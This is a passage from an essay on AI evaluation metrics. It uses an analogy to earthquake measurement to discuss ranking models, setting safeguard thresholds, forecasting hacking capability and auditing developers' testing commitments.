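Stakeholders sometimes have little to decide in a ranking of models. If one model beats another at every attack length, it ranks higher however anyone weights the lengths. But if the models' response curves cross, specialists can't rank them until someone says which attacks matter. The right measure for earthquakes also depends on the purpose. Seismologists would use seismic moment to rank earthquakes as physical events, but a government deciding which town to help first would rank the towns by intensity of shaking.

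Using a metric to trigger safeguards requires the most from both stakeholders and scientists. Scientists have to establish what level of danger a given score represents, because a metric can rank models correctly without showing this. Even an accurate measure of danger can't trigger safeguards until someone with the authority has set a cut-off.

Forecasting depends much more on evidence than on agreement. Richter's corrections for distance worked well in southern California, but Boore warns that they may not hold elsewhere and that people had often used them in other areas without checking. Even if all seismologists had agreed to use the corrections in Japan, the resulting predictions might still have been wrong.

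Yet a forecaster doesn't always need causal validity. A model's release date predicts its hacking skill to some extent, which is good enough while developers keep working as they did before. The prediction stops working if a developer starts removing hacking material from its training data, and a regulator considering whether to require this needs to know what causes hacking skill.

Stakeholder agreement is most useful independently of causal validity when a metric is used to hold developers accountable. Suppose a developer promises to run a certain hacking test and to add safeguards if the model succeeds more than 10% of the time. An auditor can check whether the developer kept its promise without knowing whether the test predicts real attacks. The auditor does need a clear rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific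 enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer had named the biology benchmarks it would use but not the accuracy level it would consider concerning, so nobody could tell whether it had broken its own rule.

The developer can comply fully with a clear rule without making hospitals any safer if the required test has little to do with real attacks. To make the developer pay for a particular attack, a court also needs evidence that the model contributed to it, which a broken promise about testing does not provide. But a regulator who waits for a fully validated test will have no rule to enforce in the meantime. It would be reasonable to enforce a clear provisional rule now and require the developer to fund research into whether the test predicts harm.
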